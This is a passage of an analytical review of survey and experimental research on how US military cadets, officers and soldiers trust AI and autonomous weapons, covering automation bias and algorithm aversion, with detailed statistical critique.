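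Some chaplains themselves distinguished legality from morality. One wrote that "just because a matter is legal, does not always mean that it is moral." Another complained that commanders stop asking questions once a military lawyer says a strike is legal. Lushenko and Carter also found that chaplains who valued upholding international law rated strikes as less moral (β = −0.17, p < .05), but not as less legal. This is the opposite of what one might expect, and suggests that some chaplains treat respect for the law as a moral question.

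Lushenko's "legitimacy paradox" was clearest for strikes in declared theaters under the stricter standard. Chaplains rated these strikes the most legal and the most moral, and supported them most. But their support was significantly lower than their ratings of legality and morality, and its correlation with each was only about .5.

Chaplains may be more likely than other officers to separate law from morality, because the Army trains them in both the laws of war and the just war tradition, which considers when and how it is right to fight. A colonel judging an AI weapon might not do the same. Lushenko could test this by asking officers to rate each system's legality and morality as well as their trust in it. If international regulation raised only the legality rating, officers would be treating it as legal protection, not as a reason to think the weapon is reliable or right to use.

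## Cadets and senior officers: differences by rank, age and experience

Writers on military technology often call young servicemembers "digital natives," meaning people who grew up with computers, and expect them to trust AI more than their commanders do. If they are right, distrust of AI should fade as today's senior officers retire.

The surveys provide little evidence of a generation gap. Cadets seem to share several of the senior officers' reservations, and rank made little difference among the officers. In an older survey about drones, combat experience did not predict whether troops preferred crewed aircraft. However, the surveys were not good at detecting a generation gap, so one may still exist.

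### The digital-native argument

Lushenko at first made a version of this argument in his article on the four-scenario experiment, suggesting that senior officers might be "primed to distrust" military AI more than junior officers, the supposed digital natives. He and the philosopher Robert Sparrow then tested the idea on cadets. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), they object to research that assumes cadets will trust AI in future wars.

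By May 2024, Lushenko was less sure that cadets were digital natives. In a podcast discussion with colleagues, Lushenko said that younger people are much more fluent in gaming and social media, but that cadets could be "digital immigrants" as much as natives. The term normally describes people who came to digital technology as adults.

It makes sense to regard cadets as new to the technology if that technology is military AI. A 20-year-old who has owned a phone since childhood has still never led a patrol along a route that a machine chose. A colonel is equally new to this, but has experience of leading patrols.

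People who use a technology a lot may also trust it less, because they have seen it fail. In his 2026 article, Lushenko cites research showing that users who start with high trust in AI lose some of it as the AI makes mistakes. He also cites a study that found that members of Generation Z, whom he defines as people born from 1997 to 2007, are skeptical of AI. Nearly all the cadets of 2023 were born in those years.

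Adam Henschke, the third speaker on the podcast, first heard the term "digital native" about ten years earlier from a Norwegian military colleague at a cyberwar workshop. It made him think that his own ideas about what people should trust might be irrelevant to a generation with different experiences. He said that if he warned soldiers not to trust a system and it turned out that they didn't, there would be no problem to solve. He saw this as a reason to survey young people rather than guess their views.

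Sparrow gave a more practical reason. Senior people decide to buy systems that others will use, and their plans may go wrong if they assume that younger people feel as they do. But he objected to then deferring to digital natives, as people often do, on the assumption that they must understand the technology better.

Sparrow described two stories about growing up with a technology. In the first, people gain wisdom. They worried about what the internet would do to their brains, and after 20 or 30 years of using it they know which worries were silly. In the second, people are corrupted. Their worries were right, but they no longer notice because they have forgotten what they gave up. Sparrow did not say which story is true of AI, but he insisted that being used to something does not mean understanding it well.

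A survey of attitudes cannot distinguish between Sparrow's two explanations. A lieutenant who has followed navigation software all her life might rate her trust in an AI route planner at four out of five whether she has learned when such software fails or has never learned to read a map well enough to notice its failures. Researchers would need to compare people's decisions with the right answers, as Kahn and colleagues did at West Point, where cadets were less likely than a similar group of civilians to follow bad advice or reject good advice.

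### What the cadets thought of machine control

Lushenko and Sparrow's cadet study used the same four types of warfare as the war-college experiment. Lushenko later said that the cadets, like the senior officers he had studied, did not want to hand decisions over to machines completely and cared whether the military's use of AI complied with domestic and international law.

These similarities are evidence against a simple generation gap. If cadets trusted AI because they grew up with computers, they would probably worry less than senior officers about who controls it. But two groups can have the same reservations and still differ in how much they trust AI overall.

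On the podcast, Lushenko said that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare," in which a machine controls tactical decisions, about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. He did not give the ratings or the number of cadets.

Cadets presumably trusted minotaur warfare less than strategic AI if training would have to raise their trust in it to the same level. The senior officers leaned the other way, at least in their support, which was highest for minotaur warfare.

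The two groups may have disagreed because they would have different places in a minotaur force. A colonel can picture a machine assigning targets to units several levels below him, while a cadet about to become a platoon leader can picture it giving him orders or taking over part of the job he is training for. The cadet would also be much closer to the enemy if the machine made a mistake. Strategic AI is remote from a lieutenant's work, so it may seem less threatening. If this explanation is right, the difference comes from rank, and cadets of any generation would become more favorable to minotaur warfare as they were promoted.

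The support for Lushenko's claim that training raises trust is less clear. To show this, researchers would have to train some cadets and not others, then compare their ratings. Lushenko mentioned no such comparison on the podcast. An experiment that varies only the level of decision and who is in control can show which kinds of AI cadets trust, but not whether training would change that trust. His claim is still plausible, because cadets spend four years getting used to things they would have found strange in high school.

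"Trained to trust" is also an odd goal when the machine is untested. Lushenko's own recommendation on the podcast was better. He wants officers at every rank, from lieutenant to colonel, to learn to plan the slow way before they use AI.

### How far the samples can be compared

Lushenko also ran a conjoint experiment on nearly 500 ROTC cadets. It took place a month after the war-college version and used the same question about trust, so the two experiments are the closest thing to a matched comparison between cadets and senior officers.

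The two groups differ in many ways that might affect their answers. The cadets were mostly around 20 years old, and many will leave the Army long before they could attend a war college. The officers had made a career of the military and were studying strategy full-time, so they had more reason than most officers to have thought about AI.

The difference in sample size can also mislead. The cadet survey had about five times as many respondents, so its margins of error would be less than half as wide. A feature that changed both groups' trust by the same small amount could easily be statistically significant for the cadets but not for the officers. Someone who listed the significant features for each group would then conclude that more features affect cadets' trust, even if the two groups thought alike.

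Percentage changes can also hide differences in trust between officers and cadets. Lushenko reported the officers' trust in the four types of warfare as percentage declines from a baseline group, such as 18.8 percent when a machine controlled strategy. Suppose the officers' baseline was 3.0 out of five, the cadets' was 3.6, and both fell by 18.8 percent. Their trust would then be about 2.4 and 2.9, so the cadets would still trust the technology about half a point more. Testing the digital-native argument requires the average ratings of officers and cadets who read the same scenarios.

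### Education and rank among serving officers

Differences among the war-college students are easier to interpret in one respect, because all of them were serving officers at the same two schools. In the four-scenario experiment, officers with more education trusted military AI less. Lushenko infers that greater or more specialized knowledge leads officers to question what AI can do in war.

That may be right, but he did not measure what the officers knew about AI. Almost every US officer has a bachelor's degree, so the more educated officers were probably those with a master's degree or a doctorate, which could have been in a subject unrelated to AI, such as history or theology. Graduate school may teach people to doubt confident claims, or skeptical people may be more likely to go to graduate school. More educated officers may also have been older or have worked in different jobs, such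 as intelligence or medicine.

Lushenko does not say how large the effect was, and in such a small sample a few people could have produced it. He also did not repeat the finding in the conjoint experiment, which he ran at the same colleges in the same month. He looked at several characteristics and beliefs in that experiment but reports only one additional result, the link between trust and favoring congressional approval.

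If education does reduce trust in AI, the AI courses that Lushenko recommends could make officers trust it less, which military leaders may not expect.

The conjoint experiment provides the only evidence on rank among serving officers. Lushenko writes that trust varied by rank "to a limited degree," and that this suggests strong professional enculturation, meaning that officers come to think alike because they spend decades in the same institution. His article gives no figures by rank.

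We would expect a small difference in this sample even if rank mattered a great deal in the military as a whole, because Lushenko deliberately included a large share of field-grade officers. A lieutenant colonel and a colonel may be only five years apart, have attended the same schools and have done similar jobs. Comparing them is little help in estimating the difference between a colonel and a lieutenant.

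The experiment also has less power to detect differences between people than between technologies, because each officer has only one rank, however many scenarios they rated. The widths of Lushenko's confidence intervals suggest that two equal halves of the sample would have to differ by roughly .05 on the zero-to-one scale, or 0.2 points on a five-point scale, to be statistically distinguishable. That is over half the effect of making a system fully autonomous. If only 15 of the officers had been captains or lieutenants, their average would have had to differ from everyone else's by about .07.

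Selection, as well as enculturation, could make senior officers alike. Some officers leave because they dislike how the military does things, and promotion boards pass over others. The colonels at a war college stayed and were promoted several times, and they might already have agreed with each other about technology when they were lieutenants.

### Air controllers and drones

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider studied what troops thought of drones before anyone surveyed US officers about AI in this way. They described the research in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2017 and published it in *Security Studies* in 2019 as "Battlefield Responses to New Technologies". Their respondents had much more direct experience of the technology than Lushenko's did, so the study is a better test of whether experience matters.

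Macdonald and Schneider (2018, *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*) surveyed about 450 people from all the services between 2014 and early 2015. Some were joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft to targets near friendly troops and clear them to fire. Others were joint fires observers, who find targets and pass on information but are not certified to control the aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider used a snowball sample, in which respondents suggest other people to survey.

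The survey presented different combat situations and asked whether respondents would prefer a crewed aircraft or a drone. Most preferred a crewed aircraft when troops were in danger. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) quotes a figure of 63 percent for situations where both the aircrew and the troops on the ground were at high risk. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes almost 90 percent for situations where the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high.

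In interviews, Macdonald and Schneider also asked controllers to choose between one A-10, an attack aircraft popular with ground troops, with a pilot on board and ten A-10s flown by remote control. The controllers chose the one with a pilot on board. Because both options used the same aircraft, a drone's weaker sensors or smaller bombs can't easily explain the choice. Askonas and Howard, one of whom had directed air strikes in Iraq, objected that a cavalryman in 1913 might have preferred one horse to ten horseless carriages.

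Macdonald and Schneider use "trust" differently from Lushenko. They call the belief that a drone can complete a mission *confidence*, and the willingness to use one *trust*. Lushenko calls the first of these trust, and the second is closer to what he calls support. When Macdonald and Schneider report that troops did not trust drones, they mean that troops would rather have had something else, such as a piloted aircraft, not necessarily that troops doubted a drone could do the job.

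#### What experience predicted

Macdonald and Schneider examined whether people who knew drones better liked them more. They compared respondents on several kinds of experience and found no statistically significant link between any kind and a preference for drones.

| Experience | Average respondent | Link with preferring drones |
|---|---|---|
| Served in Iraq or Afghanistan | – | Not significant |
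| Had controlled an armed drone in combat | – | Not significant |
| Share of controlled missions that used drones | 20 percent | Slightly higher preference among those above average (p = .308) |
| Contact with drone crews before a mission | Face to face 6 percent of the time, by phone 13 percent | Preference about double among those above average (p = .1146) |

If contact with drone crews made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about one time in nine. This is not convincing evidence that contact matters, but it doesn't show that contact has no effect. Few respondents had much contact with drone crews. They met the crews of crewed aircraft face to face twice as often and spoke with them by phone more than twice as often.

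Macdonald and Schneider conclude that preferences are strong but can change, and that more contact with crews and more practice with drones might help. They call the increases insignificant. Even a significant result would have left the cause unclear, because controllers were not randomly assigned to work with drones. Controllers who liked drones might have requested them more often, and those in units with good drone support might have had better experiences than most.

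Askonas and Howard argue that Macdonald and Schneider's study missed the people who mattered most, and that most respondents distrusted drones because they had barely worked with them. Armed drones were scarce outside special operations until about 2010, and the Marine Corps still had none of its own when Askonas and Howard wrote. The controllers with the most drone experience were in special operations units, but for security reasons Macdonald and Schneider did not ask respondents whether they belonged to one. Askonas and Howard also note that US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had suffered only one documented friendly-fire incident involving a drone, compared with dozens involving crewed aircraft, though they concede that there were far more crewed aircraft.

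Anderson and colleagues, most of whom had flown drones, made the same point with data on air strikes. The Air Force's main Predator and Reaper unit averaged 1,576 strikes a year in 2014 and 2015, and controllers on the ground directed most of them. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, over 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close," meaning near enough to friendly forces to put them at significant risk, and some hit targets within 25 meters of those forces. Anderson and colleagues believe that people who request a missile strike that close trust whoever is firing the missile.

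The figures from Anderson and colleagues show that controllers were willing to use drones, which is how Macdonald and Schneider define trust. But they don't show which aircraft controllers would have preferred. A soldier under fire may call for a drone because it is already overhead and the nearest fighter jet is 20 minutes away. Anderson and colleagues reply that drone strikes kept increasing even as more fighters became available. They say drones were often better for the job, since a Reaper's small missile can hit one room while a fighter's bomb would flatten the building. Controllers also often didn't have to choose between the two. In more than 1,500 cases, a drone crew guided a weapon that a fighter had dropped.

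Some of their objections to the sample are well founded. About half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft, and may have favored crewed aircraft for that reason. Snowball sampling tends to reach groups of friends who share opinions, so the figure of almost 90 percent may not hold for all controllers. These problems matter less for the comparison between situations, because the same sort of people answered about low-risk and high-risk missions. The finding that danger to troops increased the preference for crewed aircraft is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

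Experience might also have failed to increase support for drones because some of the doubts were correct. Foreign Affairs' *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), another reply to the study, agrees that drone pilots had a "soda straw" view of the battlefield. They saw sharp video of a small area but not what was happening around it. A controller who had worked with many drones would know this limitation especially well. The reply concludes that engineers should build better drones and that troops would then learn to trust them.

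The study is useful background for the AI surveys, but it is not evidence about AI. Anderson and colleagues argue that a controller talking to a Reaper crew is one human working with another, just as with a fighter pilot. An aircraft that chose its own targets would leave the controller with no crew to talk to. Controllers who were uneasy because the pilot was thousands of miles away might well object more strongly to having no pilot at all, but the survey did not include that question.

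### Soldiers after field exercises

More recently, an Army weapons laboratory in New Jersey surveyed over 130 soldiers, most of them American, about AI and autonomous weapons for *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2023 and September 2024, some soldiers filled in the questionnaires in person after mock-battle exercises, and others filled them in online.

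The four questionnaires had between 10 and 140 respondents each. In the one about lethal autonomous weapons, 88 respondents answered in their own words. Some would never use such a weapon, some would accept it if a person gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let AI identify, target and engage the enemy by itself. They were generally more comfortable with AI for tasks such as surveillance and target detection. The war-college officers likewise trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes.

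Soldiers expected these systems to make units deadlier and reduce their workload, but did not regard them as teammates. Many of their doubts were about batteries, bad weather and lost network connections. These concerns hardly came up in Lushenko's survey because he described the machines' precision and autonomy but not their reliability in bad weather. Several soldiers said they would have to stay close to an AI system and watch it carefully, which would cancel out some of the savings in work.

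In their written answers, soldiers also wanted the machine to tell friend from foe with at least 90 percent accuracy, and some wanted 100 percent with no chance of friendly fire. A separate questionnaire asked how confident an AI should be in its output before a soldier acted on it, and the average answer was between 70 and 80 percent. The two results are compatible, because a machine can be 75 percent confident about one blurry vehicle and still be right 95 percent of the time overall. Only 22 people answered the confidence questionnaire, and 10 answered a similar one about different rules for opening fire.

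The laboratory collected little background information about the soldiers, and Mezzacappa and colleagues report no comparison by age or rank, so the survey can't show whether privates trust AI more than sergeants or captains do. Soldiers who had just come from a field exercise disagreed widely, so even if younger and older soldiers differed on average, a soldier's age might not be a good predictor of that soldier's opinion.

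The soldiers who would make the decisions said they would be persuaded most by trying a system themselves in many different and difficult conditions, and next by hearing from other soldiers who had done so. They also wanted test results from people with no stake in the product. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that future surveys should rely less on "abstract theoretical speculations" and ask about specific systems after soldiers have used them, or at least seen them demonstrated. The same criticism applies to nearly every survey of officers and cadets.

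### Separating age from rank

A survey taken at one time can't show whether people change as they get older, because it doesn't follow anyone. It compares different people of different ages, who were also born in different years:

birth year = survey year − age

A 45-year-old colonel surveyed in October 2023 was born around 1978, and a 20-year-old cadet around 2003. If the cadet trusts AI more, that could be because he is young and will grow more cautious by 45, or because his generation grew up with smartphones and he will still trust AI when he is a colonel. Because everyone was surveyed in the same year, age and birth year contain the same information, and no statistical control can separate them. Lushenko acknowledges that his data come from a single point in time and that he did not study generational differences.

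Military careers make differences between cadets and colonels harder to explain. Colonels have higher rank, more training and more years of service, and they have stayed in the military while most of the people commissioned with them have left. Lushenko could measure and control for some of these factors, but they rise together in ordinary careers, and no colonels are young enough to compare with cadets of the same age.

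Lieutenants who served in the enlisted ranks before becoming officers are often ten years older than their fellow lieutenants, and some are 35. Comparing them with majors of the same age would hold age and generation constant while rank varied, and comparing them with younger lieutenants would hold rank constant instead. Former enlisted soldiers also differ from other officers in their experience, so neither comparison would be perfect, but both would be better than comparing cadets with colonels. Researchers could also give the same survey to civilian college students and to civilian managers in their forties. If the two civilian groups differed as much as cadets and colonels do, military rank and training would probably have little to do with the difference between cadets and colonels.

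Following the same cadets for 20 years would show how their opinions changed and whether the skeptics were more likely to leave the military. The researchers would have to keep surveying those who left and also survey new cadets every few years for comparison. Even then, if an officer trusted AI more in 2043, the reason might just be that AI had improved.

Training is the easiest of these influences to isolate, because researchers can assign it at random. They could have half of a few hundred cadets and half of a few hundred war-college students spend a week planning with a decision aid that makes known mistakes, while the rest plan without it. Everyone would then rate their trust in the aid and use it on a new problem. If the week changed the cadets' ratings much more than the war-college students', that would support Lushenko's claim that cadets can be trained to trust such systems. The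 number of mistakes participants caught, with and without the training, would show whether familiarity had made them better at judging the aid's output or, as Sparrow fears, only less critical of it.

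## How West Point cadets act on advice from an algorithm

Kahn and colleagues tested how West Point cadets act on advice, which trust ratings can't show. The 236 cadets identified aircraft as friendly or hostile before and after getting advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often cadets followed bad advice and how often they ignored good advice.

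Following a machine's bad advice is a sign of automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries, which killed three people in 2003. An automated aid made an error, and the military's usual practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings.

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

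Calibrated trust in a reliable machine can mean not intervening. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because errors and crashes are more likely if they try to correct the flight computer.

### Ten aircraft and nine kinds of advice

Kahn and colleagues reused an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 on about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

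Cadets first learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They then did five practice rounds with a clear picture, no time limit and immediate feedback, followed by ten rounds that counted. In the first five of those ten, they had ten seconds and could see enough of each feature to work out the answer. In the last five, they had seven seconds, and the picture was harder to read and sometimes hid one of the three features completely.

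If the cadet answered "friendly," for example, a message might then say that an AI algorithm had identified the aircraft as an enemy. It would add either that the algorithm had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that it was "still undergoing testing." The cadet then saw a reminder of the first answer and was asked for a final one.

Both the algorithm and the analyst were fictional. The survey software randomly assigned which of them gave the advice, how well tested the adviser was and whether the advice was right, giving eight combinations. In a ninth condition, the cadet read that the team could not make contact, and the cadet's first answer was final.

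All nine conditions were about equally common, so the "extensively tested" adviser and the untested one were each wrong about half the time. With only two possible answers, their advice was no more accurate than a coin toss. Respondents did not know this, and Kahn and colleagues mention feedback only in the practice rounds, so a cadet could discover how often the advisers were wrong only by checking the pictures carefully.

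The comparison group was the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They were about the same age as the cadets, 22 or 23 on average, but 57 percent were women, compared with 28 percent of the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues made two opposite predictions about automation bias. Cadets might be more prone to it than the public, because officers have to make decisions quickly and may not understand AI well enough to recognize its limits. Or they might be less prone to it, because West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and AI. The academy's theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine." The researchers also expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than the public, since military training emphasizes the use of decision aids. This prediction was easier to disprove, because any clear difference in automation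 bias would have confirmed one of the first two.

### Excited about AI but doubtful of its accuracy

After the ten rounds, respondents said whether they agreed with seven statements about AI. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
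| AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

Cadets saw more benefits in AI than the public did, but they also worried more about its dangers and doubted that it is more accurate than people. A cadet who expects to use AI in combat has good reason to find it both exciting and dangerous. Both groups had net agreement of just over 50 with a sixth statement, about wanting to use AI in daily life.

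Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) wrongly presents some of these net figures as the percentage of people who agreed. A net figure of 87.7 could mean that 90 percent agreed and 2.3 percent disagreed. The article also calls the adviser a chatbot, but respondents only read two sentences and never talked to it.

The experiment may have influenced these answers. Many respondents had just seen an algorithm make several mistakes when they judged whether AI is more accurate than humans. Cadets were better at the task, so they were more likely to notice the mistakes. Their doubts about AI's accuracy might be partly a reaction to an unusually bad algorithm.

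Kahn and colleagues also combined the seven statements into a single trust score from zero to one. The averages were close, at .61 for the cadets and .59 for the public, presumably because the cadets' greater enthusiasm and greater worry canceled out. The researchers call the difference statistically significant (p < .001), but their test counts each person ten times, once per round, even though each person's opinions were recorded only once. Counting each person once would reduce the test statistic from 5.5 to about 1.7, which is not significant at the five percent level.

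Even after this correction, the cadets clearly knew more about AI than the public. They scored .53 on a short quiz, compared with .27 for the public. Thirty-three of the 236 cadets answered both quiz questions fully correctly, as did only 25 of the roughly 9,000 people in the original survey.

### When cadets changed their answers

Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of rounds, compared with 11.6 percent for the public (p < .001). (The article's summary tables put the rates at 14 and 23 percent, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Either way, the cadets' rate was a little over half of the public's.)

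| Adviser | Cadets changed answer | Public changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one (p < .001). Whether the adviser was a machine made little difference to them, and the gap of 0.4 percentage points could easily be chance. Neither the testing nor the type of adviser significantly affected the young members of the public. In the full sample of 9,000, people changed their answers more often for a well-tested adviser, but only by a little under two percentage points.

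Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of calibrated trust. The response is sensible, because an officer who has never used a system has little else to go on. But the cadets were responding to a description of the adviser's reliability, and its actual record was equally bad in both cases. If a contractor describes a poor system as "extensively tested," officers who respond the same way could trust it too much.

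A better test of calibration would give the advisers real track records. One algorithm might be right 60 percent of the time and another 90 percent, and cadets would see the results after each round. Cadets with calibrated trust would gradually come to follow the more accurate algorithm more often, even if both had the same description.

Someone who follows a machine's bad advice may be easily persuaded by people too. To show that automation is the problem, researchers would need to find that people follow bad advice from a machine more often than the same advice from a person. Kahn and colleagues' analysis of automation bias includes only advice from the algorithm. Both groups changed their answers about as often on the human analyst's advice as on the algorithm's, so much of what Kahn and colleagues measured may be a general willingness to take advice.

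### How often they followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the times respondents switched from the right answer to the wrong one after the algorithm disagreed with them. They used only the five easier rounds, in which respondents could check the algorithm's advice against the picture.

Cadets made this mistake in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, compared with 9.0 percent for the public (p < .001). The researchers also report a regression that predicts much higher rates, 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The two sets of rates differ because they express nearly the same mistakes as shares of different totals.

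| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong advice (about half) | about 258 | about 796 |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |

The lower rates include rounds in which the algorithm was right, so nobody could follow wrong advice. The regression leaves those rounds out, which roughly halves the number of rounds and doubles the rates. It uses 870 rounds across both groups, somewhat fewer than expected from the table, probably because some respondents did not answer all the questions about themselves.

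The regression's rates are more useful to a commander, who wants to know how likely an officer is to follow wrong advice from an algorithm. Cadets followed such advice about one time in twelve, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 percent. The public followed it between one time in five and one time in six, with an interval of 15.0 to 21.3 percent.

Even these rates include rounds in which the respondent could not make the mistake, such as those where their first answer was already wrong and the algorithm agreed with it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, an experiment on 28 pathology experts, defines the mistake similarly, as wrong AI guidance overturning a correct first assessment. The ideal rate would divide the number of such mistakes by the number of times the first assessment was right and the AI was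 wrong.

Kahn and colleagues do not report how often first answers were right in the easier rounds, but in the practice rounds cadets got 77 percent right and the public 52 percent. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds, cadets had about 200 chances to make the mistake and made it 10 percent of the time, while the public had about 410 chances and made it 35 percent of the time. The gap between the groups may therefore be wider than in either set of published figures, because a larger share of the cadets' first answers would have been right and so open to the mistake.

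The cadets made 20 mistakes, and would have made about 46 at the public's rate. That difference is too large to be explained by chance, but an estimate based on only 20 mistakes is imprecise, and a few careless cadets could have made several of them.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gives no warning. This limit matters especially for air defense, where a crew that relies on its software may not notice an incoming missile that the software has missed. The researchers also had to leave out the harder rounds, so the results provide little evidence about cases in which a person can't check the machine's advice, which is when an officer might need it most.

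### How often they rejected right advice

Algorithm aversion was almost the same among cadets (44.4 percent) and the public (45.1 percent). Kahn and colleagues had expected cadets to be less averse, so they conclude that their third hypothesis failed. They also conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice.

The figures support neither conclusion, because they seem to include people who agreed with the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as failing to follow correct advice, and they measure following advice by whether people changed their answers. A cadet who correctly answers "enemy," gets the same answer from the algorithm and sticks with it has not changed anything. The appendix does not say whether such rounds counted as aversion, but judging by the number of cases, they almost certainly did.

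The algorithm was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers counted 229 cases of aversion. If a case required the cadet to disagree with the algorithm, cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 229 of those 258 rounds, or about 89 percent. That rate would be implausibly high, since random guessing would be wrong half the time and the cadets were wrong in 23 percent of the practice rounds. The public's figures have the same problem, with 718 cases in about 796 rounds where the algorithm was right.

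With this method, a person who never changed an answer would score about 50 percent for algorithm aversion, however often they agreed with the algorithm. Both groups rarely changed their answers, so both scored a little under 50 percent. Their similar scores, 44.4 and 45.1 percent, are therefore almost no evidence of how the two groups treat good advice.

A rough estimate of real aversion is possible. Cadets changed their answer after right advice in about 29 rounds (258 minus 229). If their first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, about 59 of the 258 were wrong, so cadets rejected about half of the algorithm's corrections. By the same calculation, the public accepted about 78 of 382 corrections and rejected about 80 percent.

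By these estimates, the cadets were less averse than the public, as Kahn and colleagues had predicted, but the estimates are too rough to confirm the hypothesis. The algorithm may have been right in slightly more or fewer than half of the rounds, and that uncertainty alone means the cadets could have accepted anywhere from under ten to about fifty corrections. The time limit may also have made first answers less accurate than in practice.

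The researchers could use their existing data to find out whether the cadets are good at using advice or just slow to change their minds. They would count only the rounds in which the algorithm was right and the cadet's first answer was wrong. In the appendix to the original study, Horowitz and Kahn did a similar analysis of people who changed their answers on an algorithm's advice, comparing switches from wrong to right with switches from right to wrong. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that were improvements rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. The researchers could compare the cadets' switches in the same way.

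Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge a different problem with their measure. A person may reject correct advice because they are confident in their own answer rather than distrustful of the machine. A cadet who has clearly seen an enemy's tail has no reason to defer to anyone, and rejecting the advice would not be aversion even if the cadet turned out to be wrong.

### Whether West Point training explains the difference

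Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they write that they cannot definitively prove this and that the cause is beyond the scope of their article. They go further in their conclusion, where they present the results as initial evidence that people can use military AI safely and effectively "with training and habituation."

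The experiment compared West Point cadets with other young people, and the two groups differ in many ways. It did not test the effect of training, because every cadet had been through West Point's program and nobody had assigned some of them to learn about AI and others not to.

#### Skill and effort

The most obvious difference between the cadets and the public is that the cadets were much better at identifying aircraft. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing, even with a clear picture and unlimited time. They therefore had more reason than the cadets to take advice.

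To see how much more, suppose a respondent is right with probability *p* and believes that the adviser is right with probability *q*. If their errors are unrelated and they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

A respondent might reasonably guess that an "extensively tested" adviser is right 80 percent of the time. If the respondent is right 52 percent of the time, as the public was in the practice rounds, the adviser has a 79 percent chance of being right when they disagree, and the respondent should switch to its answer. If the respondent is right 77 percent of the time, as the cadets were, the adviser's chance falls to 54 percent, nearly a toss-up. Two people with the same opinion of the algorithm could therefore behave very differently without either being biased.

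In Kahn and colleagues' regression, which controls for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI, cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 percent lower than the public's (p < .05). The original study also suggests that skill explains only part of the gap. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on an algorithm's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. Cadets got about one and a quarter more practice rounds right than the public, which would account for a difference of about two percentage points in how often they changed their answers, but the summary tables show a difference of nine points.

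This is good evidence that skill is not the whole explanation, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely. Someone guessing at random has a 50 percent chance of getting at least three right. In the regression, a lucky guesser would then count as being as skilled as someone who had learned the task, and some of the effect of skill would appear as an effect of West Point.

The cadets and the public may also have differed in how hard they tried. The cadets took the survey for course credit, while the public took it through survey companies. A group that scores close to chance on a fairly simple task probably includes some people who weren't trying, and such people may change an answer for no reason.

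#### Knowledge of AI

In the regression, neither background in AI nor general trust in AI significantly affected whether people followed bad advice. If training protected the cadets by teaching them about AI, one would expect people who know more about AI to follow less bad advice. By contrast, *Bias in the Loop (2025)*, an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting emissions data from company reports, found that people who were skeptical of AI caught more of its errors. Kahn and colleagues had only 870 rounds and few mistakes to analyze, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of either background or trust.

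Kahn and colleagues also cite the original study's main finding, that reliance on AI first rises and then falls as people learn more about it. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. In their model, people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer on an algorithm's advice. This rose to 25 percent for people with more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets are further along this curve than the public and so closer to calibrated trust.

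That depends on where the curve peaks. In Horowitz and Kahn's simple averages, reliance peaks at a background score of a little over .2 on a scale from zero to one. The cadets' average of .41 is well past that, and the young public's .25 is close to it. But in the regression that accounts for age, education and other differences, the effect of a background score *x* is 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*², which peaks at

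x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ .42

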